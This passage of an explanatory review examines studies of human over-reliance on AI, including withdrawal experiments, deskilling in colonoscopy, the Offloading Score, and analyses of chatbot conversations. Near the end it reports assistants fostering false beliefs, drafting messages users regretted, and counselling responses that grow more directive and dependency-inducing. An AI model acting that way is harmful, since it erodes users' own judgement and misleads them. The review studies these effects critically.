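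The fall in accuracy is strong evidence of over-reliance. Since the AI's answers were nearly all wrong, almost anyone who answered correctly must have known or guessed the answer without its help. People with AI therefore kept only about a third of the correct answers they would have given alone (9.2 / 27.5). In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people kept about 69 per cent. One likely reason is that people consulted the film AI far more often, on more than five of the six questions when no money was at stake. Another is that people can check a puzzle by reasoning, but cannot work out the colour of a turtle they don't remember.

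In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, so the result could not depend on who chose to ask for it. Without money at stake, people declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions when they saw the AI's answers and 35 per cent when they did not. Accuracy was 7 per cent with the answers and 27 per cent without them. This design is useful for studying AI summaries in search engines, which appear whether or not people want them.

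Whether it is sensible to delegate to an AI depends on what people have reason to expect from it, so the result could reflect sensible delegation even though the AI was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the AI's errors rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. It was also reasonable to expect correct answers. When the researchers tried several stronger models, all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

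People with AI erred mainly by believing its answers, and less by misjudging when they were confident enough to answer. The payments in three of the experiments help to show this. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid only if they were more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In the experiment that measured confidence, those with AI averaged 73.5 out of 100 and declined 2 per cent of the questions, which makes sense if they believed their ratings. Those without AI averaged only 37.7, yet declined just 21 per cent. Although averages hide differences between questions, the group without AI seems to have answered too often given its own confidence.

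People were more careful when money was at stake. They asked the AI for help slightly less often, and their accuracy with it rose from 7–11 per cent to 14–17 per cent, still well below the accuracy of people without AI. The researchers conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to do so. That fits the data, although a stake of 10 cents is small. The experiments also don't show what happens when the AI is usually right. In that case, it would be mostly a benefit if fewer people said "I don't know", because people would know more.

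### Whether it matters that the adviser is an AI

Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues included a group that received the same answers from a person. Their results show that people follow confident wrong answers from an AI, but not whether they would be less likely to follow those answers from a person. Marcoccia and colleagues call the deference in their experiments striking because people usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. But that figure comes from other studies, in which people had their own estimate to defend, and many people have no such estimate when asked the colour of a cartoon turtle.

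Comparing AI advice with human-written advice would not isolate the effect of the source, because the two also differ in wording, length and accuracy. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes two ways to hold the advice constant. Researchers can mislead participants about who wrote it, or select human advisers whose recommendations match the AI's. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the first method in 2022, and a new analysis of their data found that people changed their answers by similar amounts whether the advice was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. The paper treats this result as only suggestive, and the data come from everyday questions that need no expertise.

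Labels have a clearer effect on what people think of advice. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that people rated the same AI advice higher for quality and fit with the situation when it carried an expert's label than when it had no label. Both differences were moderate, at about half a standard deviation. Style also affected ratings, since people found the experts' advice more readable than the AI's even when both carried the AI label. The study collected only ratings and stated intentions, so it doesn't show whether the expert label would change how people invest.

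*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes a design that separates the effect of the advice's style from the effect of its stated source. It randomly assigns people to see financial advice with the correct label, no label or a wrong label. The wrong labels vary, so that each style of advice appears under both of the labels that don't match it. The design works only if people notice the label. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty arguments in written comments, between 82 and 88 per cent of participants in each of four conditions correctly identified the source information they had seen, and a smaller share did so in the fifth. Participants trusted comments with a human label clearly more than those with an AI label.

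These studies suggest that a label can change how people judge advice without changing how far they follow it. In an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller, cited by von Felten and colleagues, calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed people's perceptions of it but not their use of its advice. An AI label can make perceptions more or less favourable. People trusted comments less under an AI label, but they expected more from a mouse that supposedly contained AI, and Yu and colleagues' participants expected a chatbot to save them far more time than a highly intelligent person would. People may look to AI for speed and to other people for judgement, so researchers who use a source control for perceived help have to specify which kind of help they mean.

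## Experiments that take the AI away

Dependence on AI is hard to detect while people still have the AI. In a withdrawal test, one group works with an AI and another works without it. Researchers then take the AI away and give both groups the same task. They can compare how well people perform, how readily they give up, and how frustrated or upset they feel.

These experiments need a comparison because almost anyone does worse when help is taken away. *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 80 people judged whether news items were real. Discussing the items with an AI raised their accuracy from about 60 per cent to 90 per cent. On new items without the AI, their accuracy fell back to about 60 per cent. Since this was no worse than before they used the AI, the 30-point fall came from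 losing its help rather than any ability of their own.

### Why doing worse without AI may not be dependence

Even if people who had AI do worse than people who never had it, they may simply have missed some practice. Suppose two beginners spend an hour writing letters on a computer, one by typing and the other by dictating. The one who typed will probably be faster on a typing test afterwards. That doesn't make the other person dependent on dictation, and an hour of typing might close the gap.

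Surprise can also lower performance. People who lose a tool halfway through a task have to change their method, and they may resent it. The change on the screen can also distract them, whatever was removed. Researchers can address these problems by announcing the removal in advance and by giving the other group something that disappears at the same moment. They can also let people continue without AI for longer to see whether the gap closes, which none of the experiments described below did.

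It is difficult to keep participants from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 35 per cent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25 per cent still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. In an online experiment without such checks, some of the "unassisted" answers may come from a chatbot.

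The people who would struggle most without AI may refuse to take part, so a withdrawal test can underestimate dependence as well as overestimate it. Many developers turned down METR's offer of paid work without AI, though not necessarily because they would have struggled.

### Fractions and reading after a chatbot disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, people solved 15 fraction problems. One group had a chatbot (GPT-5) in a sidebar for the first 12, and everyone did the last three alone. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get a correct reply. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

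The second experiment repeated this with a better comparison, and the third used reading questions. The table gives the results for the last three questions in each experiment, which everyone was supposed to answer without AI.

| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after having AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
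| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after having AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

Much of the 17-point gap in the first experiment may come from which participants were analysed. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with the chatbot could meet the second requirement by copying its answers, even if they couldn't do fractions. The exclusions therefore removed 26 per cent of the people who worked alone but only 3 per cent of those with AI, which left more weak solvers in the AI group.

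If the excluded people would have solved one in ten of the final problems, including them would lower the average to about 57 per cent for those who worked alone and 56 per cent for those who had used AI, almost eliminating the gap. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but anyone excluded for a low score had solved at most two of the first 12 problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may have inflated the gap, and they designed the second experiment to fix this.

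In that experiment, everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them. This time they excluded similar shares of the two groups, 12 per cent of those with AI and 13 per cent of those without. People who worked alone also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the easy problems and disappeared when the chatbot did, so the loss of a sidebar can't explain why one group did worse.

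The gap shrank to 6 points, or one problem for every five or six people. It was still larger than chance would easily produce, and it was 7 points among people who had solved all three easy problems. This experiment gives much better evidence than the first that using the chatbot lowered performance afterwards, though the effect is small.

Missed practice could explain much of it. One of the three final problems was identical to one that people had already seen while the chatbot was available. People without AI had to work it out or see the solution after getting it wrong, whereas people with AI could have copied the answer without reading it.

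The instructions also differed. Liu and colleagues encouraged people without AI to use pen and paper and take their time, but encouraged the others to use the AI. The group without AI was therefore more likely to have written working to refer to when the sidebars disappeared. Surprise probably played a smaller part, because the researchers had told people that the chatbot would be unavailable for some problems, though not which ones.

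### Whether people gave up more easily

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of reduced persistence, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But people may also skip a problem because they don't know how to start it, which is more likely if they have missed the practice. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

The reading experiment offers better evidence of reduced persistence. People answered five practice questions for an American college admission test, with or without AI, and then three more without it. Those who had used AI skipped more of the last three questions and solved fewer. The researchers counted an answer in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. The AI group's missed practice is a less convincing explanation here, because five questions can hardly improve an adult's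 reading, although they may teach the format.

Still, a small number of people may account for the difference in skipping. When Liu and colleagues removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group, its skipping rate fell from 8 to 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in the group without AI. The advice given to the two groups also differed again, since only those without AI were told to take their time.

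In all three experiments, extra skipping made up about half the gap in problems solved, and extra wrong answers made up the rest. The evidence that people performed worse is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more easily.

Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels like more effort. They also suggest that people who never work through a difficulty don't learn what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. The researchers tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might last for months or only a few hours.

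### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had mainly used the chatbot. Sixty-one per cent said they had used it to get answers directly.

| Reported use of AI | People | Solved without AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
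| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the chatbot, so these results don't establish that asking for answers does harm or that asking for hints is safe. The last two rows show how much that choice can matter. Hardly anyone in either row had used AI, yet those who had declined it scored 12 points higher than those who had never been offered it. The chatbot can't have taught people who didn't use it, so those who declined were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. If so, those who asked for answers may have been less skilled or less determined before they used the chatbot.

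The four groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems at the beginning, which is some evidence that they were comparable. But performance on one-step problems may not predict who will persevere with three-step problems.

Because the researchers assigned access at random, the reliable comparison is between everyone who had access and everyone who did not. If the chatbot affected only the 61 per cent who asked for answers, the overall gap of 6 points implies that it lowered their scores by about 10 points on average (6 / 0.61).

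Liu and colleagues report no ratings of how helpful people found the chatbot, so it is unclear whether those who asked it for answers felt well served or realised that they were learning nothing.

### Feeling successful after the AI has gone

Li, Bianchi and colleagues asked people how they thought they had done, both with AI and after it was taken away, in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026). In their main experiment, people played the endings of three games of Othello, a board game. One group of 111 could consult an AI coach (GPT-5.5) during the first game, and another group of 100 played all three alone. The researchers gave the coach the best next move, which it would reveal if asked.

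Players who had the coach's help finished the first game with an average of 27.26 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.52 for those without it. They also rated their performance higher, at 3.14 compared with 2.01 on a scale from 1 to 7. The coach improved both their play and their sense of success, although the average player in both groups still lost, since winning takes more than 32 discs.

Everyone played the next two games alone. Players who had used the coach averaged 0.25 discs more than the others, with a plausible range from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more, so the coach may have made no difference. Yet the players who had used it rated their success higher, at 2.95 against 2.51.

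The ratings partly reflected performance, with a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and the number of discs players had won. But given that correlation, the tiny difference in discs would predict a difference in ratings of about 0.03 standard deviations, and the actual difference was 0.32. Players may have carried over a good impression from the first game, or they may have believed that the coach had taught them something. They rated their own success, not the coach, so the ratings don't show how much credit they gave to AI.

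These players also showed no sign of distress. Li and colleagues gave them the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, which includes frustration, and found that after the last game the groups differed reliably only in perceived success. A single rating after three minutes of Othello is a weak test of distress, but the other experiments provide even less evidence.

Losing the AI did no detectable harm here, although it did in the second fractions experiment. The two results may not conflict by much, because an effect of the same relative size would have left players about 0.6 discs per game worse off, which is at the edge of the plausible range. The Othello players also knew from the consent form that they would play the later games without AI. They had to make their first move alone and send the coach at least five messages, and Li and colleagues had admitted only people who could write a good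 prompt. Any of these conditions could have made players think more than the people in the fractions experiment who typed "answer?" into a sidebar.

### Doing well with AI and doing well later

Among players with the coach, those who won more discs with its help tended to win fewer without it. The correlation was -0.307, so assisted scores accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in later scores. As a group, these players did not fall behind those who never had the coach, so the correlation doesn't mean that success with AI made people worse.

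How people used the coach is a more likely explanation. Players who asked more often for the next move did better in the first game (a correlation of 0.375) and worse in the later ones (-0.222). How often players explained their own thinking to the coach had almost no relation to their first result, but those who did it more did better in the later games (0.358). In an earlier study of 139 Connect Four players, Li and colleagues also found that those who did well alone had explained their thinking more often.

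Othello players who explained their thinking in at least 40 per cent of their messages won 1.78 more discs per game than players who never had the AI coach. The researchers did not assign anyone to explain their thinking, however, so the difference could be due to this way of using the AI, or explaining may be a habit of people who were already studying the board and played better for that reason.

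Players' feelings during the first game were a poor guide to how well they would do alone. Those who later scored at or above the median had rated their success with the coach lower than the other players had (2.72 against 3.66), and had found the coach less easy to use. Li and colleagues made many such comparisons without correcting for the number of them, so these results need to be replicated.

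Two players, whom the researchers picked as extreme cases, illustrate the pattern. One opened with "where?!" and then sent "now?" four times in a 68-second conversation, and narrowly won. This player strongly agreed that the coach's replies matched what they wanted, but averaged only 24 discs when playing alone. The other asked about general principles, such as whether to choose edge squares, and lost badly with 19 discs. This player called the coach's advice "not helpful" and then tied for the best score in the study when playing alone.

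Both players judged their own results sensibly. Once the coach had gone, the first lowered their rating of success from 6 to 1, and the second raised theirs from 2 to 5. Their opinions of the coach were also reasonable as judgements of how much it helped with the game they were playing, but they didn't show what the players would be able to do next.

### Whether learners notice what they have missed

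In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided nearly a thousand secondary school students into three groups for mathematics practice. One group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which, according to KQED, the researchers had instructed to protect learning by giving hints without the answer. The third group had neither.

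During practice, grades were 48 per cent higher with GPT Base and 127 per cent higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. When the students then worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17 per cent lower than those who had never had it. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm, but KQED reports that its users did no better on the test than students who had practised without AI.

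The students misjudged how much they had learned. According to PsyPost, those with GPT Base felt they had learned as much as their classmates, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. On the test, the GPT Base group did worse than their classmates and the GPT Tutor group did no better. Even high-achieving students were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The students may have been right that AI helped them with the practice problems, where their grades rose sharply, and wrong only to assume that they could now do such problems alone.

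Programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had a more accurate sense of what they had learned. All 52 were new to Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it, and half had access to an AI assistant (GPT-4o) that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17 per cent difference, though it is about 15 per cent of the available points. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

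Surprise probably doesn't explain the AI users' lower scores, because Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says the researchers had told participants about the quiz. A lack of practice fits the details much better. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, compared with one for the typical AI user. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding mistakes in code. Nobody had known Trio beforehand, so the AI users had failed to gain a skill. This is different from losing an existing skill, which some researchers fear is happening to practising doctors.

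Participants who used AI found the programming task easier than the others did, but they reported learning less. Some commented afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Both their sense of ease and their sense of learning seem to have been accurate, but a single question about whether AI had helped would not have distinguished between them.

But the programmers answered these questions after the quiz, when they had just found out how much they didn't know. If the researchers had asked before the quiz, the AI users might have been as optimistic as the students.

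A measure of reliance that counted only how much AI-written code people accepted would also have grouped together six AI users whose quiz scores differed widely. Four of them had the assistant write all their code and asked it nothing else, and they averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. The other two also had it write their code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86 per cent. Two people are far too few to show that asking questions made the difference, especially as they chose to ask them.

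### Judging news over four weeks

These experiments all either ended within about a day of practice or tested people only once afterwards, so they reveal little about a lasting pattern. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

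Discussing the items with the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 points. But over the month, accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last. Nearly all of the decline came from people taking fake items for real. The baseline for the decline is the end of the first session, when participants had already used the chatbot, and not "before the study started", as MIT News describes it.

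Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation. The study can't establish this, because it had no group that did the same task for a month without AI. People might have become bored or careless by the third session anyway. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out, which suggests that the task didn't hold everyone's interest.

Accuracy at the start of each session is a better test of lasting dependence, because participants had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. It was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, a difference that could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues take the steeper decline at the end of sessions as a sign of short-term dependence or fatigue after using the chatbot. But judging by their reported margins of error, the difference between the two declines could also be due to chance.

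Rani and colleagues also asked participants whether the chatbot had taught them to tell true from false. Eighteen people, or 27 per cent, were doubtful at first but said by the end that it had. The paper presents them as people who felt they were improving while they got worse. But the decline is an average over all 67 participants, and the paper gives no separate accuracy figures for these 18, so some of them may have improved.

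The sorting of participants is also shaky. The paper quotes one person's remark about being "fairly passive" as an example of both growing scepticism towards the AI and growing dependence on it. Both readings are possible, since someone can let a chatbot do all the checking and also conclude that it has taught them nothing.

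## Records of how people work with AI tools

Most of the experiments so far measured people's answers or their ability to work alone. Recordings and logs of people working with AI can show which parts of a task they hand over, such as planning, writing or testing, and whether they paste in the result, rewrite it, test it or ignore it.

Ratings depend on what people notice and remember, and accept-or-reject counts capture only the outcome of a session. Records of what people type and click during the session avoid both problems, but they leave out thoughts people don't express, including whether they feel helped.

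### How the Offloading Score works

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, use recordings to estimate how much of a task people hand over. A program on the participant's computer logs clicks and keystrokes and takes screenshots. A language model groups these into steps, such as writing a prompt or testing a timer. Another model picks out the steps that involved AI and replaces each with the steps an average person would have needed to get equally far without it. If n is the number of steps in the recording and m is the number in the version without AI:

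offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose someone builds a web page in six steps, one of which is accepting a layout from an AI. If an average person would have needed five steps to make the layout, the page would have taken 5 + 5 = 10 steps without AI, and the score is (10 − 6) / 10, or 0.4. A score of 0 means the AI saved no steps, and a score near 1 means it saved almost all of them.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance programmers, who each built one of four small web applications, such as a recipe finder, using any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour to work and the rest had four hours. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a valid measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the time limit had no effect.

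| | One hour | Four hours | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Share of the final code that came from AI | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental load (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

In the recordings, programmers who had one hour used AI to carry out the work more often than those who had four (38.5 per cent of their interactions, against 29.6). They also reused its output almost unchanged more often (25.6 per cent against 11.9). The programmers who had four hours used AI more for planning (39.8 per cent against 33.3) and rejected more of its output (22.8 per cent against 15.6).

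The label "rejected" is broad. The model that labelled the interactions had instructions to choose it whenever the later steps showed no clear use of the output, and to ignore any learning that left no visible trace. Ben, who kept his answer about the kettle but found the chatbot's explanation useful, would count as having rejected its help.

### What the score adds to a simple count

Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score captures reliance better than measures based on usage or self-report, but the trial gives only weak support for this. The share of code from AI nearly tripled under time pressure. With 40 people, the difference between p-values of 0.018 and 0.072 is no evidence that one measure is better than the other. The share of steps that involved AI also separated the groups, but the researchers left it out of their comparison and reported it elsewhere in the paper.

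Measuring that share doesn't require simulating work without AI. If every AI-assisted step had counted as six human steps, the scores calculated from the shares in the table would be about 0.45 and 0.33, close to the actual scores. This rough calculation uses averages, but it suggests that the simulation contributed little to the difference between the groups.

The score can also rise when someone uses AI no more than before but does less of the work themselves. Both groups averaged almost the same number of AI-assisted steps (17 and 18), but those with one hour took fewer steps of their own (132 compared with 157). If the person building the web page runs out of time and skips two of their own steps, the recording has four steps and the version without AI has eight, so the score rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

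The simulated steps are uncertain. In one published example, a programmer asked an AI how to add a recipe search and read its plan. In the simulated replacement, the programmer also writes, runs and tests the search. If the programmer did some of that work later in the session, the version without AI counts it twice. Twenty participants checked replacements for five of their own steps and rated over 60 per cent of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility, but a plausible list of steps can still be too long. The score stayed about the same when the researchers used a different model or reworded some of the steps, so it is consistent, but it could still be wrong.

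Using an average person as the benchmark hides large differences between users. An expert might have needed only two steps to make the layout, which would give a score of (7 − 6) / 7, or 0.14. A beginner who needed 19 would score (24 − 6) / 24, or 0.75. The method gives both 0.4. Padmakumar and colleagues chose an average because estimates for individuals would be noisier, which is reasonable for comparing groups. But averaging makes the score much less useful for detecting dependence, since the beginner may be unable to manage without AI and the expert could easily do so.

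Finally, the score uses steps as a measure of effort. Choosing how to store an application's data and reloading a page may each count as one step, and ten minutes of thought may not appear in the recording at all. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

Participants in the trial estimated how they and the AI had divided the thinking. Those with higher scores tended to credit the AI with more of it, but the correlation was only 0.23 and could be due to chance. They also tended to feel less strongly that the project was their own work (a correlation of −0.37). Participants weren't asked whether the AI had been helpful, and neither of these questions measures that, because someone may be happy to hand over the thinking or may resent having done so.

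### Programmers who offloaded a lot and understood their code

After the task, participants answered ten questions about how their own program worked, and a language model marked the answers against the code. Across all 40 people, the correlation between offloading and understanding was −0.145, which could easily be due to chance. It strengthened to −0.440 when Padmakumar and colleagues excluded 11 people who had offloaded a moderate or large amount and still understood their code. They used the remaining data to propose a threshold for over-reliance. But almost any pattern will strengthen if the people who contradict it are removed, so the threshold needs testing on new participants.

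Five of those 11 people said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. One described planning back and forth with the AI, "not wanting to limit themselves to one line of thinking". Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that heavy offloading can be appropriate when people use AI to learn. That is plausible, but fewer than half of the group gave this reason, and some may have understood their programs because they were already better programmers.

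Seven other participants had high offloading scores and poor understanding. Four of them said they could have done the work themselves but used AI out of habit or to save time. In interviews, some programmers in this group did not know that their own program contained certain features. The offloading score doesn't distinguish these seven from the people who were learning, so researchers need a separate measure of understanding.

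A low score can also mean either that people chose to think for themselves or that they didn't know what the AI could do. Two programmers who had offloaded little said they would have used AI more if they had known its capabilities.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Medical records kept over months might show whether a skill is fading, which a recording of one afternoon can't. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off.

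In the three months before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined with the AI off. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI made doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it.

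With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. That is also below the earlier 28.4 per cent, though the difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become less watchful whether or not the AI was on, and the AI may have made up for only part of the loss. But the same pattern would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

The mix of patients probably changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may have lowered detection. But the figures omit the screening examinations that had stopped, so the total workload may have grown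 much less. The effect of a change in patients is harder to rule out, because Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by results closer to average. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be due to chance. The two centres with the highest rates also had the largest falls. A comparison with centres that had not introduced AI would have helped, but the study had none.

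Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Osmani doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool does a task reliably, doctors practise it less and turn their attention to other tasks. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI off. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their own study "hypothesis-generating".

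*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this one study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues have since followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, that looked 5 millimetres or larger.

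| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did reliably worse after losing the AI than before they had it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding such a polyp fell by 7 per cent, with a plausible range from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 per cent after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

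The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may hardly have relied on it. The less experienced doctors' third phase came about 17 months after their first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Neither study recorded how helpful the doctors found the AI, so we can't tell from them whether the doctors who felt most helped lost the most skill.

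### Bans and outages

Government bans and server outages cut off access to a chatbot whether or not people are willing to work without it. Studying them therefore avoids one weakness of METR's second experiment, in which many developers refused to work without AI. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) uses Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT to study programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. The ban had no systematic effect on experienced programmers' total output, and the amount of routine work they did, such as fixing bugs, fell only slightly. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code during the ban.

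If the less experienced programmers had depended on ChatGPT to do their work, their output should have fallen. The result suggests that ChatGPT was slowing them down on complex tasks, whether or not they realised it. But the study covers only the short-term effects of losing an early version of ChatGPT. Some of the programmers may never have used it, and others may have got around the ban. GitHub activity doesn't show whether anyone was distressed or had to work longer hours to keep up.

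The working paper *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* looks at distress more directly, through Reddit discussions of a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024. It describes dependency as a mix of emotional attachment, functional reliance and changes in how people think. The posts can illustrate these reactions but can't show how common they are, because people who barely noticed the outage had little reason to write about it.

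### What users rate highly in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, the source of the earlier example of compulsive AI use, is a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest for "disempowerment potential", the paper's term for the risk that users will adopt false beliefs or let the AI make moral judgements, make personal decisions or take personal actions for them. The second model separately rated signs of reliance and dependency, such as difficulty functioning without AI.

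Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and was the most common severe kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1 per cent of those about software development. It was also more common in conversations with stronger signs of dependency.

The low figure for software partly reflects how the paper defines disempowerment. Losing a skill counts only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. The paper's example of a loss that doesn't count is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A programmer who can't write code without AI could therefore be dependent on it without counting as disempowered.

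The analysis examined each conversation separately, so it could not show whether someone had behaved the same way for months or managed well on days without AI. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of cases, but one level is a large difference on a four-level scale, and a conversation rated "moderate" might really be "mild".

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs, and most of these users showed no regret. The share of thumbs up was well below average when users had acted on the AI's words and regretted it. Some of these users had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted, and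 later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

The most likely explanation is that people lower their ratings only for harm they notice. A thumbs up is closer to a measure of perceived help than of dependence, and it measures perceived help only roughly, because it covers a whole conversation and comes only from people who chose to give a rating. Someone who can't get through the day without a chatbot may be grateful for every reply, while another person may dislike a reply that makes them think but still benefit from it, as one of the Othello players may have done.

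The ratings also don't prove that users prefer disempowering replies, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer to the same message. The subject may also affect the ratings, since a conversation about a painful break-up may get more thumbs up than one about a spreadsheet, whatever the AI writes. However, the researchers found the same pattern across subject areas, which makes that explanation less likely.

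### Testing the assistant instead of the user

Researchers can also test whether an AI behaves in ways that might encourage dependence. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) presents Cognitive Atrophy Bench, a test built from 1,576 real counselling conversations. Versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen responded to the clients' messages, and clinically trained reviewers scored a sample of the responses. A response scores as riskier if, for example, it gives firm instructions, assumes things about the client or asks closed questions instead of open ones.

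The overall risk index is the average of four scores between 0 and 1. For replies to single messages, Claude scored 0.80 for dependency-inducing patterns, 0.43 for poorly judged empathy, 0.27 for response style and 0.58 for specific warning signs, which gives:

(0.80 + 0.43 + 0.27 + 0.58) / 4 = 0.52

This was the lowest of the five, and GPT's 0.61 was the highest. Gemini and Qwen both had an overall index of 0.60, but their scores for dependency-inducing patterns were 0.81, practically the same as Claude's. Claude's advantage over them came mainly from response style, because it asked far more open questions. A developer who looked only at the overall index could wrongly conclude that Claude did less to encourage dependence than Gemini or Qwen.

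In ten-turn conversations, all five models moved towards closed questions. Badawi and Dolatabadi (2026) write in *When AI helps too much*, a summary for general readers, that every model also became increasingly directive. However, in the paper's detailed results, Gemini and Qwen became more directive but Llama mostly stayed close to where it started, and Qwen made fewer recommendations as the conversations went on.

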